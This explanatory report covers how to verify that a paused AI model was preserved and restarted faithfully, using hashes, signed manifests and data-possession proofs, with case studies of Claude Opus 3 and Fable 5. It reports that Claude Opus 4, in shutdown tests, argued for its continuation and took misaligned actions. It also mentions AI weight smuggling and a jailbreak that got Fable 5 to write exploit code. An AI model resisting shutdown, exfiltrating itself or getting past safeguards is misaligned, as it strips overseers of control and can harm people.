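# How to verify that a paused AI system was preserved and restarted faithfully

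## What a faithful restart means and who would check it

Companies that run large AI models regularly take them out of service, usually to free computers for a newer model. The retired model remains as a set of files, consisting mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. A copy of the weights saved at one moment, with any files saved alongside, is called a checkpoint. Months or years later, the company may load the checkpoint and run the model again. A regulator, a former user or conceivably the model itself may then ask whether this is the same system that stopped.

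A restart is faithful if the running system uses the preserved state unchanged, or with every change declared. The preserved state is everything kept for the restart, which usually includes more than the weights. The operator stores, restarts and serves the model, and a verifier is anyone who checks the operator's claims. As far as public documents show, no laboratory runs a complete scheme for proving that a restart was faithful. Some parts of such a scheme are in daily use across the software industry, some have been tested in an experiment or two, and many have only been proposed.

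### Why anyone would want proof

The most practical reason to verify a restart is accountability. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report a median of about 16.4 months between release and retirement, based on a small sample of 22 model retirements at three providers. The EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems keep certain documents for ten years, but its retention rules do not require the model itself to stay available. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and the provider updates the model before the regulator investigates. Anyone who reruns the old version to find the cause needs to know that it really is the old version, as do researchers who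 compare past models with present ones.

The safety argument starts from how models behave when they face replacement. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of the company's publicly released Claude models. It also describes tests that put Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios where it was about to be taken offline for good. The model argued for its own continuation, by ethical means where it could, and took what the company calls concerning misaligned actions when the scenario left it no other option. A model that expects to come back has less reason to resist a pause, and proof of preservation should reassure it more than a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that humans and AI can miss out on mutual gains when credible commitments are hard to make. The evidence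 is thin, though, because the tests put a 2025 model in made-up situations and Anthropic reports no test of whether an assurance of preservation changes the behaviour.

Anthropic also gives the models' possible welfare as a reason, but calls it the most speculative one. The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes the promise as a precedent but doubts that it would help any model directly. It distinguishes the abstract model from the instance running on particular hardware and from the thread of a single conversation, and argues that a copy of the weights on a disk probably preserves neither the instance nor the thread. A person whose DNA was stored for use in future humans would not expect to survive as one of them. If a model reasons about itself this way, the promise will not reassure it, and so will not help with safety either.

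Others think that present models have no stake in the matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes one such view in his discussion of Anthropic's promise, that current language models are "a stateless bag of floating point numbers". If that is right, the welfare reason no longer applies. The safety reason still partly applies, since a model that acts to avoid shutdown causes trouble whether or not it has anything at stake. The accountability and research reasons apply in either case.

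### What the operator has to keep

In a hypothetical example, an operator has a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. This size is realistic: Moonshot AI's openly released language model, *Kimi K2 Base*, has one trillion in total. Each parameter takes two bytes in the common 16-bit format, according to *TierCheck* (2026), which describes how training systems save their work. The checkpoint is therefore 2 TB, or two million blocks of 1 MB. The operator pauses the model on 1 January 2027 and restarts it 547 days later, on 1 July 2028.

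The weights make up almost all of those bytes, but they are not the whole system. A user's copy of a Moonshot repository, Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, lists 62 weight files along with a configuration file, a file of generation settings and a chat template, which arranges instructions and messages into the single text the model receives. The listing for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* also shows the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into numbered pieces. Its settings file is 4.83 kB, while the weight files are up to 9.81 GB each.

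Small files like these matter, and operators do change them. According to Moonshot's changelog for Kimi K2, reprinted by the model-hosting company FriendliAI, Moonshot changed the tokenizer code on 15 July 2025 and fixed a chat template fault that had broken tool use over several turns. Three days later it changed the template again, along with the default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's first message. No entry mentions the weights. Someone who checked only the weight files would have missed both changes to the system.

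Numerical precision is easy to overlook because it concerns how the machine handles the numbers after loading them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a test in which a model of 166.7 billion parameters was trained further from the same checkpoint file three times, once in a 16-bit format and twice in an 8-bit format with different rounding rules. Over the last 50 steps, the average loss, a measure of prediction error, of one 8-bit run was within 0.0005 of the 16-bit run's. The other 8-bit run's loss was 0.022 higher, and its gradients, which set the corrections to the weights at each step, were 51% larger. The test covered training, and serving a model at lower precision may change it less, but the number format belongs in the record.

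To resume training, the operator would need to store far more than 2 TB. *Saving and Loading Models*, a manual page for the widely used software library PyTorch, shows a resumable checkpoint that includes the number of passes through the data, the latest loss and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Common optimizers keep running averages for every parameter. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) finds that this state accounts for most of a checkpoint's size and that training cannot properly restart without it. The Olmo-core software uses 4 bytes per parameter for the weights and 4 for each of two running averages, so the trillion-parameter model would fill 12 TB. The checkpoint also includes the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator, which take almost no room. The invented operator plans no further training, so it needs only the 2 TB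 of weights.

That leaves memory and context. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the parts of an AI system by how fast each disappears. Data in the chips' own memory disappears first, including the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the model reuses while it writes. The context window, meaning the full text in front of the model, is normally lost when the request ends unless someone has logged it. An agent's saved notes and the documents it can look up last longer but keep changing, while weights are relatively stable. The operator therefore has to decide on 1 January 2027 which perishable parts to save, because it cannot recover them later. *Model weight preservation* uses "weights" to mean the weights, the architecture and the code that runs them, but not what a model picks up in conversation. A restart that drops every conversation can still be faithful, provided the operator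 declares that they were dropped.

### The basic tools

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a standard choice, produces a 32-byte digest. If one bit of the file changes, so does the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. *Model Weight Registry*, an explanatory article, concludes that a model's identity should start from the exact bytes loaded, not from its name.

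Ku and Siddiqui used digests this way on their own data. One author sent the other the table of retirements, and the recipient computed its SHA-256 digest, which matched the one in the accompanying notes. This confirmed that they had the same file, but, as they say, it did not make the table more complete.

Checking a single digest of a 2 TB checkpoint requires reading all 2 TB. A Merkle tree lets a verifier check one block without reading the rest. The operator hashes each of the two million blocks separately, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one 32-byte digest remains. This digest, called the root, fixes the contents and order of all the blocks. Two million blocks need 21 rounds of pairing, since 2 to the power of 21 is about 2.1 million. To show that a particular block belongs to the checkpoint, the operator provides the block and at most 21 neighbouring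 digests, or 672 bytes of digests. The verifier hashes the block, combines the result with each neighbouring digest in turn, and checks that the final digest matches the root.

A digital signature on the root shows that the holder of a particular key endorsed it. The operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The signature cannot show that the root belongs to the right model, and anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

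A commitment is a published value that fixes some content in advance without revealing it. The root of a Merkle tree can serve as a commitment to the weights, since nobody will guess 2 TB of numbers. But an outsider could work out a short system prompt by hashing likely wordings until one matched, so the operator adds a long random string before hashing and reveals it only when opening the commitment. *Hashmarks*, a proposal for testing AI on sensitive questions, similarly has experts hash the correct answers and developers hash the model's answers, so the two sides can compare hashes without circulating the answers. *Safety cases we can check together* suggests that every deployed version of a model carry a published hash as part of its name, which would give outsiders a fixed reference from before any dispute began.

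The last tool is the nonce, a fresh random value that the verifier sends so that an old answer cannot pass for a new one. Suppose the verifier sends a new number on 1 July 2028, and the operator has to sign it together with its statement. A recording from 2027 would contain the wrong number. The signature proves that the answer is recent, but not that it is true. An operator could compute the 32-byte root in January 2027, delete the weights, and still sign the same root with each new nonce. To catch this, the answer has to depend on both the random value and the contents of the file. For instance, the value can determine which blocks of the file the operator must produce.

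### Six claims inside one

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and argument can bear on how likely it is to be true. They add that some important claims do not admit verification. "The restart was faithful" is too loose to test as it stands. Depending on what the operator has promised, it may contain any of these:

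1. The operator stored the right state.
2. The stored state stayed intact.
3. Nobody ran or altered it in secret during the pause.
4. The operator restored the latest version.
5. That version is what now runs.
6. The stated time has passed.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A file can stay intact for years and still be the wrong file. *Proof of retention*, a proposal for regular public evidence that a laboratory still holds a retired model, concedes that the laboratory could register a file of zeros and retain it faithfully. *Modelstamp* (2026), which presents a tool for checking model files before a computer loads them, warns that a file that passes the check matches its record but may still be harmful or wrong.

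Secret use is harder to exclude, because copying leaves the original untouched. The operator in the example could load a copy in March 2027, retrain it for another purpose and run it for a year, and all two million blocks would still match in July 2028. To rule this out, a checker would have to show that no machine a copy might have reached had used it. Secret use matters most when the operator paused the model because it was dangerous. *Model weight preservation* discusses Olle Häggström's worry that outsiders might steal such weights, or that an AI system might smuggle them out.

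The claim that the restarted copy is the latest version rules out rollback, which means restoring a genuine but older state. Suppose the operator had also saved the model on 1 November 2026, before a final round of training. That copy has its own correct digest and valid signature. If the operator loads it in July 2028, it will pass every test of integrity and authorship. Only a trustworthy record of which copy came last would expose the switch.

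Having the right file on disk does not prove that the model in it is the one answering requests. Ku and Siddiqui compared 50 approve-or-decline cases across Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommended as its replacement. The models' usual decisions differed in 19 cases. The two models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the gap, but a silent substitution could change outcomes. Comparing answers is an imprecise way to detect a substitution, because an unchanged model's answers can also vary. In two sets of 100 model-and-case pairs, each pair was run three times with deliberate randomness switched off. The decision varied in 2 pairs in each set, and the wording of the reasons varied in 40 pairs in one set and 24 in the other.

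*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a more direct check. Before an agent runs, a monitor compares the model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions, and blocks the run if any of them differ. The monitor runs in the same process as the agent and signs nothing, so it would not persuade anyone who distrusts the operator. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list "model version attestation" among the capabilities their field still lacks. They mean a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration and context that produced it. Trusted hardware is one possible way to provide it.

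Elapsed time does not change a file's contents. The checkpoint has the same digest on 2 January 2027 as on 1 July 2028, so evidence of the 547 days has to come from somewhere else.

### Two very different verifiers

An outside body, such as a regulator, an auditor or a court, can record the 32-byte root in January 2027, store it securely, and run the comparison 18 months later with its own computer, its own clock and nonces it chose itself, without ever holding the weights. What it can conclude still depends on the access the operator gives it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish investigators who have the weights and training records, those who have only logs and prompts, and those who can observe only inputs and outputs. An external regulator typically starts in the last group, which can draw only the weakest conclusions.

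The restored model is much less able to check, because it receives only the inputs that the operator gives it, and the operator can alter any of them. The operator's software supplies the date, and the operator's machine computes and returns any hash of the model's weights. The model might check a signature by working through the arithmetic itself, but it would have received the public key through those same inputs, or through training that the operator may also have controlled. It also cannot keep a key secret from the operator, who holds both its weights and its context.

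*Proof of retention* reports that models often show "a certain paranoia" when they discuss such questions, and finds this fair enough in something that perceives only through a stream of text. It adds that cryptographic verification seems to give them confidence. That is an impression from conversations, and the confidence would mean little on its own, since a forged proof would also arrive as text. An outside body could check and send the model the result, but the message would still have to pass through the operator's machines.

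## Two real cases: the retirement of Claude Opus 3 and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 but kept it partly available, and it suspended Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days before restoring it. It appears not to have published a digest or signed record of the weights in either case. The two cases therefore show how well outsiders can verify that a model was preserved using only announcements and ordinary public access.

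### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's promise of November 2025 covers publicly released models and any model that it puts to significant internal use from then on, and lasts for at least the lifetime of the company. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them rise roughly in proportion to their number, but it describes keeping the weights as a small and low-cost step. *Model weight preservation* gives estimates from three chatbots, which all put the cost of storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's weights below $100 a year. These estimates are weak evidence, but they agree with Anthropic's description.

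Apart from safety and the models' possible welfare, Anthropic gave two reasons for the promise. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with current ones.

The company also interviews each model it retires. Staff ask about the model's development and use, record any preferences it has about future models, and store the transcripts with the weights. They do not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who value a model facing retirement. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

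In a later document on the character and values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic mentions an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also says that it will try to find a way to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist, and that retirement may be better thought of as "potentially a pause". Anthropic does not say in either document whether it keeps the tokenizer, the system prompts or the software that ran the model.

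### Claude Opus 3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through the full retirement process under Anthropic's deprecation commitments. Retirement normally ends public access, and requests to retired models fail on Anthropic's own platforms. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic made an exception for this model. It never completely stopped running, because paying subscribers could still use it on the claude.ai website and developers could apply for access through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model.

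In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its thoughts outside the usual exchange of questions and answers. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Opus 3 was to write weekly essays for at least three months. Staff would review the essays and post them by hand without editing, vetoing one only for a strong reason. The essays are poor evidence that the model was preserved, because Anthropic chooses the prompts, runs the model and publishes the results. Anthropic also warns that a model's interview answers can depend on whether it believes the interaction is legitimate and whether it trusts the company.

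Anthropic did not extend this arrangement to other models. Its public status list, *Model deprecations*, shows seven more that the company retired between February and November 2026, including Claude Opus 4. Some may remain available for a while through Amazon or Google, which set their own retirement dates, but outsiders will have no model to examine after those dates.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, describing them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which was meant for everyone, ran behind classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, for instance, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was notified. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards removed and went to a small group of trusted organisations.

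Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed to comply at roughly 90 minutes.

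Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government did not publish the order at the time. The first public account of it therefore came from the company. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, confirmed the order when he lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post on X: "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Fable 5 returned the next day. There may be another pause, since Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to a letter described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

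The dispute concerned a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models could do the same, but the company trained a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

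The system that returned on 1 July was therefore different from the one Anthropic had switched off, even if every weight was the same. Suppose a programmer sent Fable 5 a harmless debugging request in early June and got an answer, then sent it again in July and triggered the new classifier. The second answer would come from Opus 4.8, a model with different weights. A check of Fable 5's weight files would not detect this, and the programmer would still be using the same model name, claude-fable-5.

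Anthropic does not say whether the weights stayed the same. The natural reading of its account is that they did, because the classifier is a separate system. But Anthropic also says that some of Fable 5's defences come from training the model to decline dangerous requests, and more training of that kind would have changed the weights. Anthropic disclosed the new classifier and its main drawback, but outsiders could not confirm that it had listed every change.

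### What outsiders could check

The evidence is weakest on whether Anthropic stored the right weights and kept them intact. For Opus 3, the company published its general promise, a retirement date and a model name that included a date, claude-3-opus-20240229. The general promise also covered Fable 5, but that model's name had no date. Anthropic assigns the names itself, so both claims rested on its word. There is little reason to doubt its word about Fable 5, a new flagship that it wanted back on sale as soon as possible. There is more reason for doubt about an archived model that nobody uses, because a damaged file could go unnoticed for years.

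Anthropic never claimed that Fable 5 lay idle during the suspension, and the underlying model was clearly in use. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the new safeguards, which presumably meant running the model behind them. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to selected users. These included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Outsiders knew about these uses because Anthropic or the press reported them, and could not have detected unreported ones. Similarly, subscribers could see that Opus 3 was running, but not whether Anthropic had also retrained a copy for some other purpose.

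Rollback was hardly a concern for Opus 3, since Anthropic's list shows only one version of it. The latest version of Fable 5 is harder to identify. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that Anthropic was retreating from hidden limits on the model after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Someone comparing the July system with the June one would first have to choose a day in June, and the status list would not help because it has only one entry for claude-fable-5.

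An outsider can only tell which model is now answering by studying its answers. A user who had saved answers from before the suspension could send the same prompts again, but even an unchanged model varies its wording. Anthropic's API makes the comparison harder because, on recent models, it rejects any change to the temperature, the setting that controls deliberate randomness. Repeating many prompts might reveal a much weaker substitute but could easily miss a small amount of retraining. The notices about Opus 4.8 help a little, but they also come from Anthropic's software.

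Outsiders were much better able to check the timing of the Fable 5 suspension without relying on Anthropic. Customers could see their requests fail from the evening of 12 June, journalists covered the shutdown as it happened, and a cabinet member confirmed when it began and ended. Opus 3 never stopped completely, so there was no pause to measure, although users could record when general API access ended.

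### Later evidence and other laboratories

Anthropic does not appear to have published any proof of preservation since. Its status list repeats the promise and links to the original announcement, but it includes no digests, no mention of an outside audit and none of the regular evidence that the proof-of-retention proposal calls for.

OpenAI does not appear to have made a similar promise. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, restored it after some paying users asked for more time, and then set a new retirement date of 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that nothing would change in the API for the time being, but this concerns only access, which a company can end without deleting the weights or continue while changing the model. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen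 at other AI laboratories. Companies that release their weights openly, as Moonshot does, need such a promise less because anyone can keep a copy.

### Is preserving weights worth it?

Mowshowitz applauded the promise, though he assumed that Anthropic was already keeping the weights. He mainly argued that future models will know how companies treated earlier ones and will form expectations from it, so a company that wants cooperation later should behave cooperatively now. This argument does not require models to be conscious. He saw a gap in the promise because it lasts only as long as Anthropic does, and he thought Anthropic could commit to having others take over the weights if the company failed.

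The interviews drew more doubt. Several users whom Mowshowitz quotes did not believe that Sonnet 3.6 was neutral about its retirement. One said that recent Claude models are more reserved with Anthropic's staff and proposed bringing in trusted outside interviewers. Mowshowitz was reluctant to treat either version of the model as the real one, because an interview and a long friendly chat both shape the answers. He also quotes Simon Willison, the software developer who made the "bag of floating point numbers" remark. Willison finds the welfare argument bizarre but fully supports archiving weights.

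In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström also accepts most of the case. He finds the reasons about users and research fairly obvious and thinks models' possible welfare deserves some precaution, but he objects to the safety reason. He argues that if a company adopts a policy because the opposite policy might provoke an AI into dangerous behaviour, it should not have built and deployed that AI.

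His other objection is to keeping weights that may be dangerous. He imagines Anthropic discovering, some time after release, that a model has such extreme abilities in biological weapons or hacking that the risk of theft or escape might make keeping its weights reckless. He thinks this is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the commitment. The Fable 5 case began in a similar but milder way, when something that researchers found just after release alarmed officials, but the order restricted access to the model and Anthropic preserved it. One reader replied to Häggström that a company could keep such a model offline in a high-security facility, study it for a limited period and then delete it.

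*Model weight preservation*, a post on the blog *Meditations on Digital Minds*, finds Häggström's concern fairly compelling. It says an unconditional promise to preserve weights might make it easier to strike deals with a misaligned AI, but doubts that anyone would believe the promise and considers one with safety exceptions more credible. Anthropic's exception for legally required deletion is a narrow step in that direction.

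On this view, most of the good will come from the precedent, which makes later, more useful measures easier to adopt and encourages companies to avoid actions they cannot undo. The blogger is less convinced by training models to want their weights preserved and then preserving them. That would give the models something they want, but a company could as easily train them to want two plus two to equal four.

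The blogger also suggests that Anthropic use its retirement interviews to ask models what they think of preservation, after explaining the main positions to them. In the blogger's own conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. These are a few informal answers, and the wording of the question may have influenced them. An operator who acted on them would have further changes to declare at the restart.

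## Signed checkpoints and the proof-of-retention proposal

Anthropic could have used existing software to publish a signed record of either model. Companies that offer models for download have started to sign them so that users can detect tampering, and an operator could sign a checkpoint the same way before a pause. A verifier could then check the files at the restart, but until then it would not know whether the operator still had them. *Proof of retention*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, is a proposal for checking this during the pause.

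### How a signed manifest works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, hosts a widely backed project for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the project's first full release in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the project's file format as a standard that other tools can follow.

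The OpenSSF software covers all of a model's files with one signature. It hashes every file, lists each digest with the file's path in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The manifest needs a fixed order and layout because the same entries in another order would have a different digest. If the operator signed each file separately, a verifier would have to collect and check every signature, and someone could mix validly signed files from different versions. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the manifest and its signature go into one separate file, so the model files don't change.

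*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the check. The verifier first decides whose signatures to accept, then verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again and compares each digest with the one in the manifest. If any digest differs, the check fails. CoSAI recommends doing this just before the machine loads the model into memory, since someone could alter the files after an earlier check.

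The operator can sign a checkpoint with a private key that it guards for years, with a certificate from an authority that the verifier trusts, or through Sigstore, a free signing service. A signer using Sigstore logs in with an existing account, and the service issues a short-lived certificate that ties the account to a temporary key. The service also records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how the verifier checks the signature by naming the account it expects.

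CoSAI treats every signature as a claim by a named party, in the form "model X has been generated with this digest, as attested by identity A". The verifier has to decide whether to believe A, because a false claim can still carry a valid signature. But an operator that signs a false claim leaves lasting evidence of what it claimed.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that two model libraries, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have integrated the format. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, says NVIDIA signs all its own published models in NGC, but describes Google's work as a prototype. Both accounts come from organisations with a stake in the project. In these libraries, the signature protects a model on its way from publisher to user. No laboratory appears to have published a signed manifest for a retired model whose weights it keeps private.

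### A restart check on the 2 TB checkpoint

The hypothetical operator's checkpoint might consist of 200 weight files of 10 GB each. On 1 January 2027 the operator lists these files in a manifest, along with the configuration file, the generation settings, the tokenizer, the chat template and the system prompt. The system prompt is easy to forget because it is often stored in the serving software, separately from the weights. The manifest has 205 entries and takes up a few dozen kilobytes. The operator signs it and sends it to a regulator, who stores it with the operator's public key.

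On 1 July 2028 an inspector from the regulator runs the check on the operator's premises. Suppose 204 files match but the chat template does not. If the operator declared a new template, the restart can still be faithful. Otherwise, the inspector has found an undeclared change. Because each file has its own digest, the inspector can also see that the weights are unaffected.

The inspector also has to look for files that the manifest does not list. An operator could leave all 205 files unchanged and add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the serving software applies on top of the originals. CoSAI suggests that model libraries reject uploads containing components that the manifest does not list, and an inspector could apply the same rule.

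A full check takes little time for an event that happens once in 18 months. Sigstore reports that signing a 14 GB model takes 2.1 seconds and verifying it takes 1.8 seconds. At that verification rate, the 2 TB checkpoint would take a little over four minutes. The archive may well be slower, since Sigstore used a machine with 48 virtual processors for an earlier benchmark. Disks that deliver 1 GB per second would need 33 minutes just to read the files.

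The check depends on the regulator's copy of the manifest. If the regulator had no copy, the operator could sign a new manifest in June 2028 for whatever files it had and date it January 2027. The regulator can also use its copy to detect a rollback, since the checkpoint from November 2026 would match its own manifest but not the one in the regulator's safe.

CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. The same risk is a reason to sign a checkpoint when it enters service, well before anyone decides to pause the system. The inspector would need evidence beyond the signature, such as a measurement by trusted hardware, to learn what the machine loads.

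### When the weights change format

By July 2028 the operator may want to run the model in an 8-bit format to save memory. This would shrink the weights from 2 TB to about 1 TB and change every weight file's digest. The digests would also change if the operator moved the same weights to another file format or stored them as 100 files of 20 GB. A hash depends only on a file's bytes, so a mismatch looks the same after harmless repackaging as after secret retraining.

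CoSAI wants the producer to create a new signature for every derived model, including one with reduced precision. It also describes provenance claims, which state that a model came from a particular process with particular inputs. The operator could use one as a signed conversion record containing the root digest of the 16-bit checkpoint, the exact version of the conversion program, its settings, and the root digest of the 8-bit result. The settings have to include the rounding rule, which made a clear difference in the Olmo-core test.

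A verifier with the original files can test such a record by running the same conversion program again. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the new files should match bit for bit, and the verifier does not have to trust the operator's account. Some conversion programs use sample texts to decide how to round, and their results may differ slightly between machines. The verifier would then have to accept small numerical differences, which might hide a small undeclared change.

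This only works if the operator keeps the original 16-bit files, because the conversion can't be reversed. Rounding to the nearest hundredth, for example, turns both 0.137 and 0.142 into 0.14, and nobody can tell afterwards which number was there before. If the operator deletes the originals after converting them, the only evidence for the record is the signer's word.

Some of the software for this exists. CoSAI listed signed provenance as an aim for future releases of the OpenSSF library, and the 2025 format had a section for annotations that the software did not yet support. The Sigstore project shows how to use GitHub or Google's cloud to produce provenance records for models in SLSA, a common format for recording how software was built. A laboratory that converts weights on its own machines would have to set up something equivalent.

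### The proposal

If the operator's disks failed in March 2027, the manifest would not reveal the loss until July 2028, when it might be too late to find another copy. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes why storage companies might hide such a loss. Some want to protect their reputation, and others discard data that customers rarely open so that they can sell the space again. A similar incentive could apply to a retired model that nobody opens.

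*Proof of retention* proposes that a laboratory register a digest of a model's file when it archives the model. At regular intervals, the laboratory would post a short mathematical proof that it still holds the matching file. Anyone could check the proof without the file leaving the laboratory. The author hopes that future models will treat these records as evidence that a laboratory keeps its promises, and that this trust will make bargaining with those models easier.

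The author compares the arrangement with anaesthesia, which patients accept because of a century of professional and legal practice. Years of published proofs might build similar confidence. Laboratories could begin voluntarily, and standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could formalise the procedure later. No laboratory is known to have adopted it.

The proof-of-retention proposal puts the storage cost at a few hundred dollars a year, or $10,000 over thirty years with redundancy, and calls this well under 0.1% of the cost of training. The percentage is right for any model that cost much more than $10 million to train. But the estimate uses ordinary cloud prices. A laboratory that guards its weights against theft would probably pay more, and the auditor's time would add to the cost. Even at ten times the price, cost would hardly be a reason for a large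 laboratory to refuse.

### How to prove possession of a file

The verifier needs a question that the laboratory can answer only if it still has the file. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) starts with a simple one. Before the file is archived, someone with access to it picks a secret random key, computes a digest from the key and the whole file, and keeps the key and the digest. Months later, the verifier reveals the key and asks for the digest. The laboratory could not have computed the digest before learning the key, so it needs the file to answer.

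Each key works only once, and the laboratory has to read the entire file every time. Juels and Kaliski consider this too much work for a storage company with many large files, but it looks reasonable for a single archived model. Monthly checks from February 2027 to July 2028 would take 18 full reads, and the 18 keys and digests would fit in about 1 KB. Each check would catch even a single changed bit. The main drawbacks are that outsiders depend on whoever prepared the keys and digests, and that the keys eventually run out.

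*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007), the original paper by Ateniese's group, offers a method that reads only a sample of the file. It has four steps:

1. **Tags.** Whoever sets up the scheme treats each block as one very large whole number, b. The tag for block number i is (h(W) × g^b)^d. Here g is a public number, d is a secret exponent, W combines a secret value with i, and h is a hash function. The calculation keeps only remainders after division by a public number N, the product of two secret primes. The laboratory stores the tags beside the file. Because each tag includes the block's number, the laboratory cannot use block 8 to answer a question about block 7.
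2. **Challenge.** The verifier sends two fresh random keys. One selects the blocks, say 460 of them, and the other gives each selected block a random multiplier. The verifier also picks a secret number s and sends g^s.
3. **Response.** The laboratory multiplies each selected block by its multiplier and adds up the products to get a total, M. It raises g^s to the power M and hashes the result. It also combines the 460 tags into one value, using the same multipliers, and returns this value with the hash.
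4. **Check.** The verifier uses another exponent to undo d in the combined tag and divides out the parts that came from the block numbers. If the laboratory used the right blocks, g^M remains. The verifier raises this to the power s, hashes it and compares the result with the laboratory's hash.

Both sides compute g^(sM), but the verifier does so without seeing any of the blocks. The multipliers matter because a laboratory could otherwise throw the blocks away and keep only their sum. If two blocks are the numbers 5 and 3 and the multipliers are 2 and 7, then M is 31. Next month the multipliers might be 4 and 1, which makes M 23. A laboratory that had kept only the sum, 8, could not work out either total.

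For a 4 GB file, Ateniese and colleagues calculate a challenge of 168 bytes and a response of 148 bytes, and neither grows with the file. At 128 bytes each, the tags for the two million blocks in the example would take up 256 MB, or 0.013% of the checkpoint's size. These figures assume a 1,024-bit N, which is too short by present standards. Doubling its length would double the size of the tags. The method also depends on the difficulty of breaking RSA, a common form of encryption that a large quantum computer could defeat, so a laboratory might have to replace the scheme over thirty years.

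### What a random check catches

A challenge misses the damage only if every block it selects is intact. If a share f of the blocks is damaged, a random block is intact with probability 1 − f, so a challenge that covers c random blocks catches the damage with probability 1 − (1 − f)^c. For 1% damage and 460 blocks, 0.99^460 is about 0.0098, so the challenge catches the damage about 99% of the time. Ateniese and colleagues use these numbers for a file of 10,000 blocks, but 460 blocks are also enough for a file of two million, because the probability depends on the share of blocks damaged and hardly at all on the file's size.

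In the example, 1% means 20,000 blocks, or 20 GB. Smaller damage is harder to find, even over the 18 monthly challenges:

| Damaged blocks | Share of checkpoint | Caught by one challenge | Caught by 18 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1% | 99.0% | over 99.99% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 36.9% | 99.97% |
| 200 | 0.01% | 4.5% | 56.3% |
| 1 | 0.00005% | 0.023% | 0.41% |

The last column assumes the damage occurred before the first challenge. The challenges would almost immediately expose a laboratory that deleted a large part of the weights, but they would almost certainly miss one altered block, which holds 500,000 of the trillion parameters. Larger samples do not solve this, since a 99% chance of finding one bad block requires checking 99% of the file.

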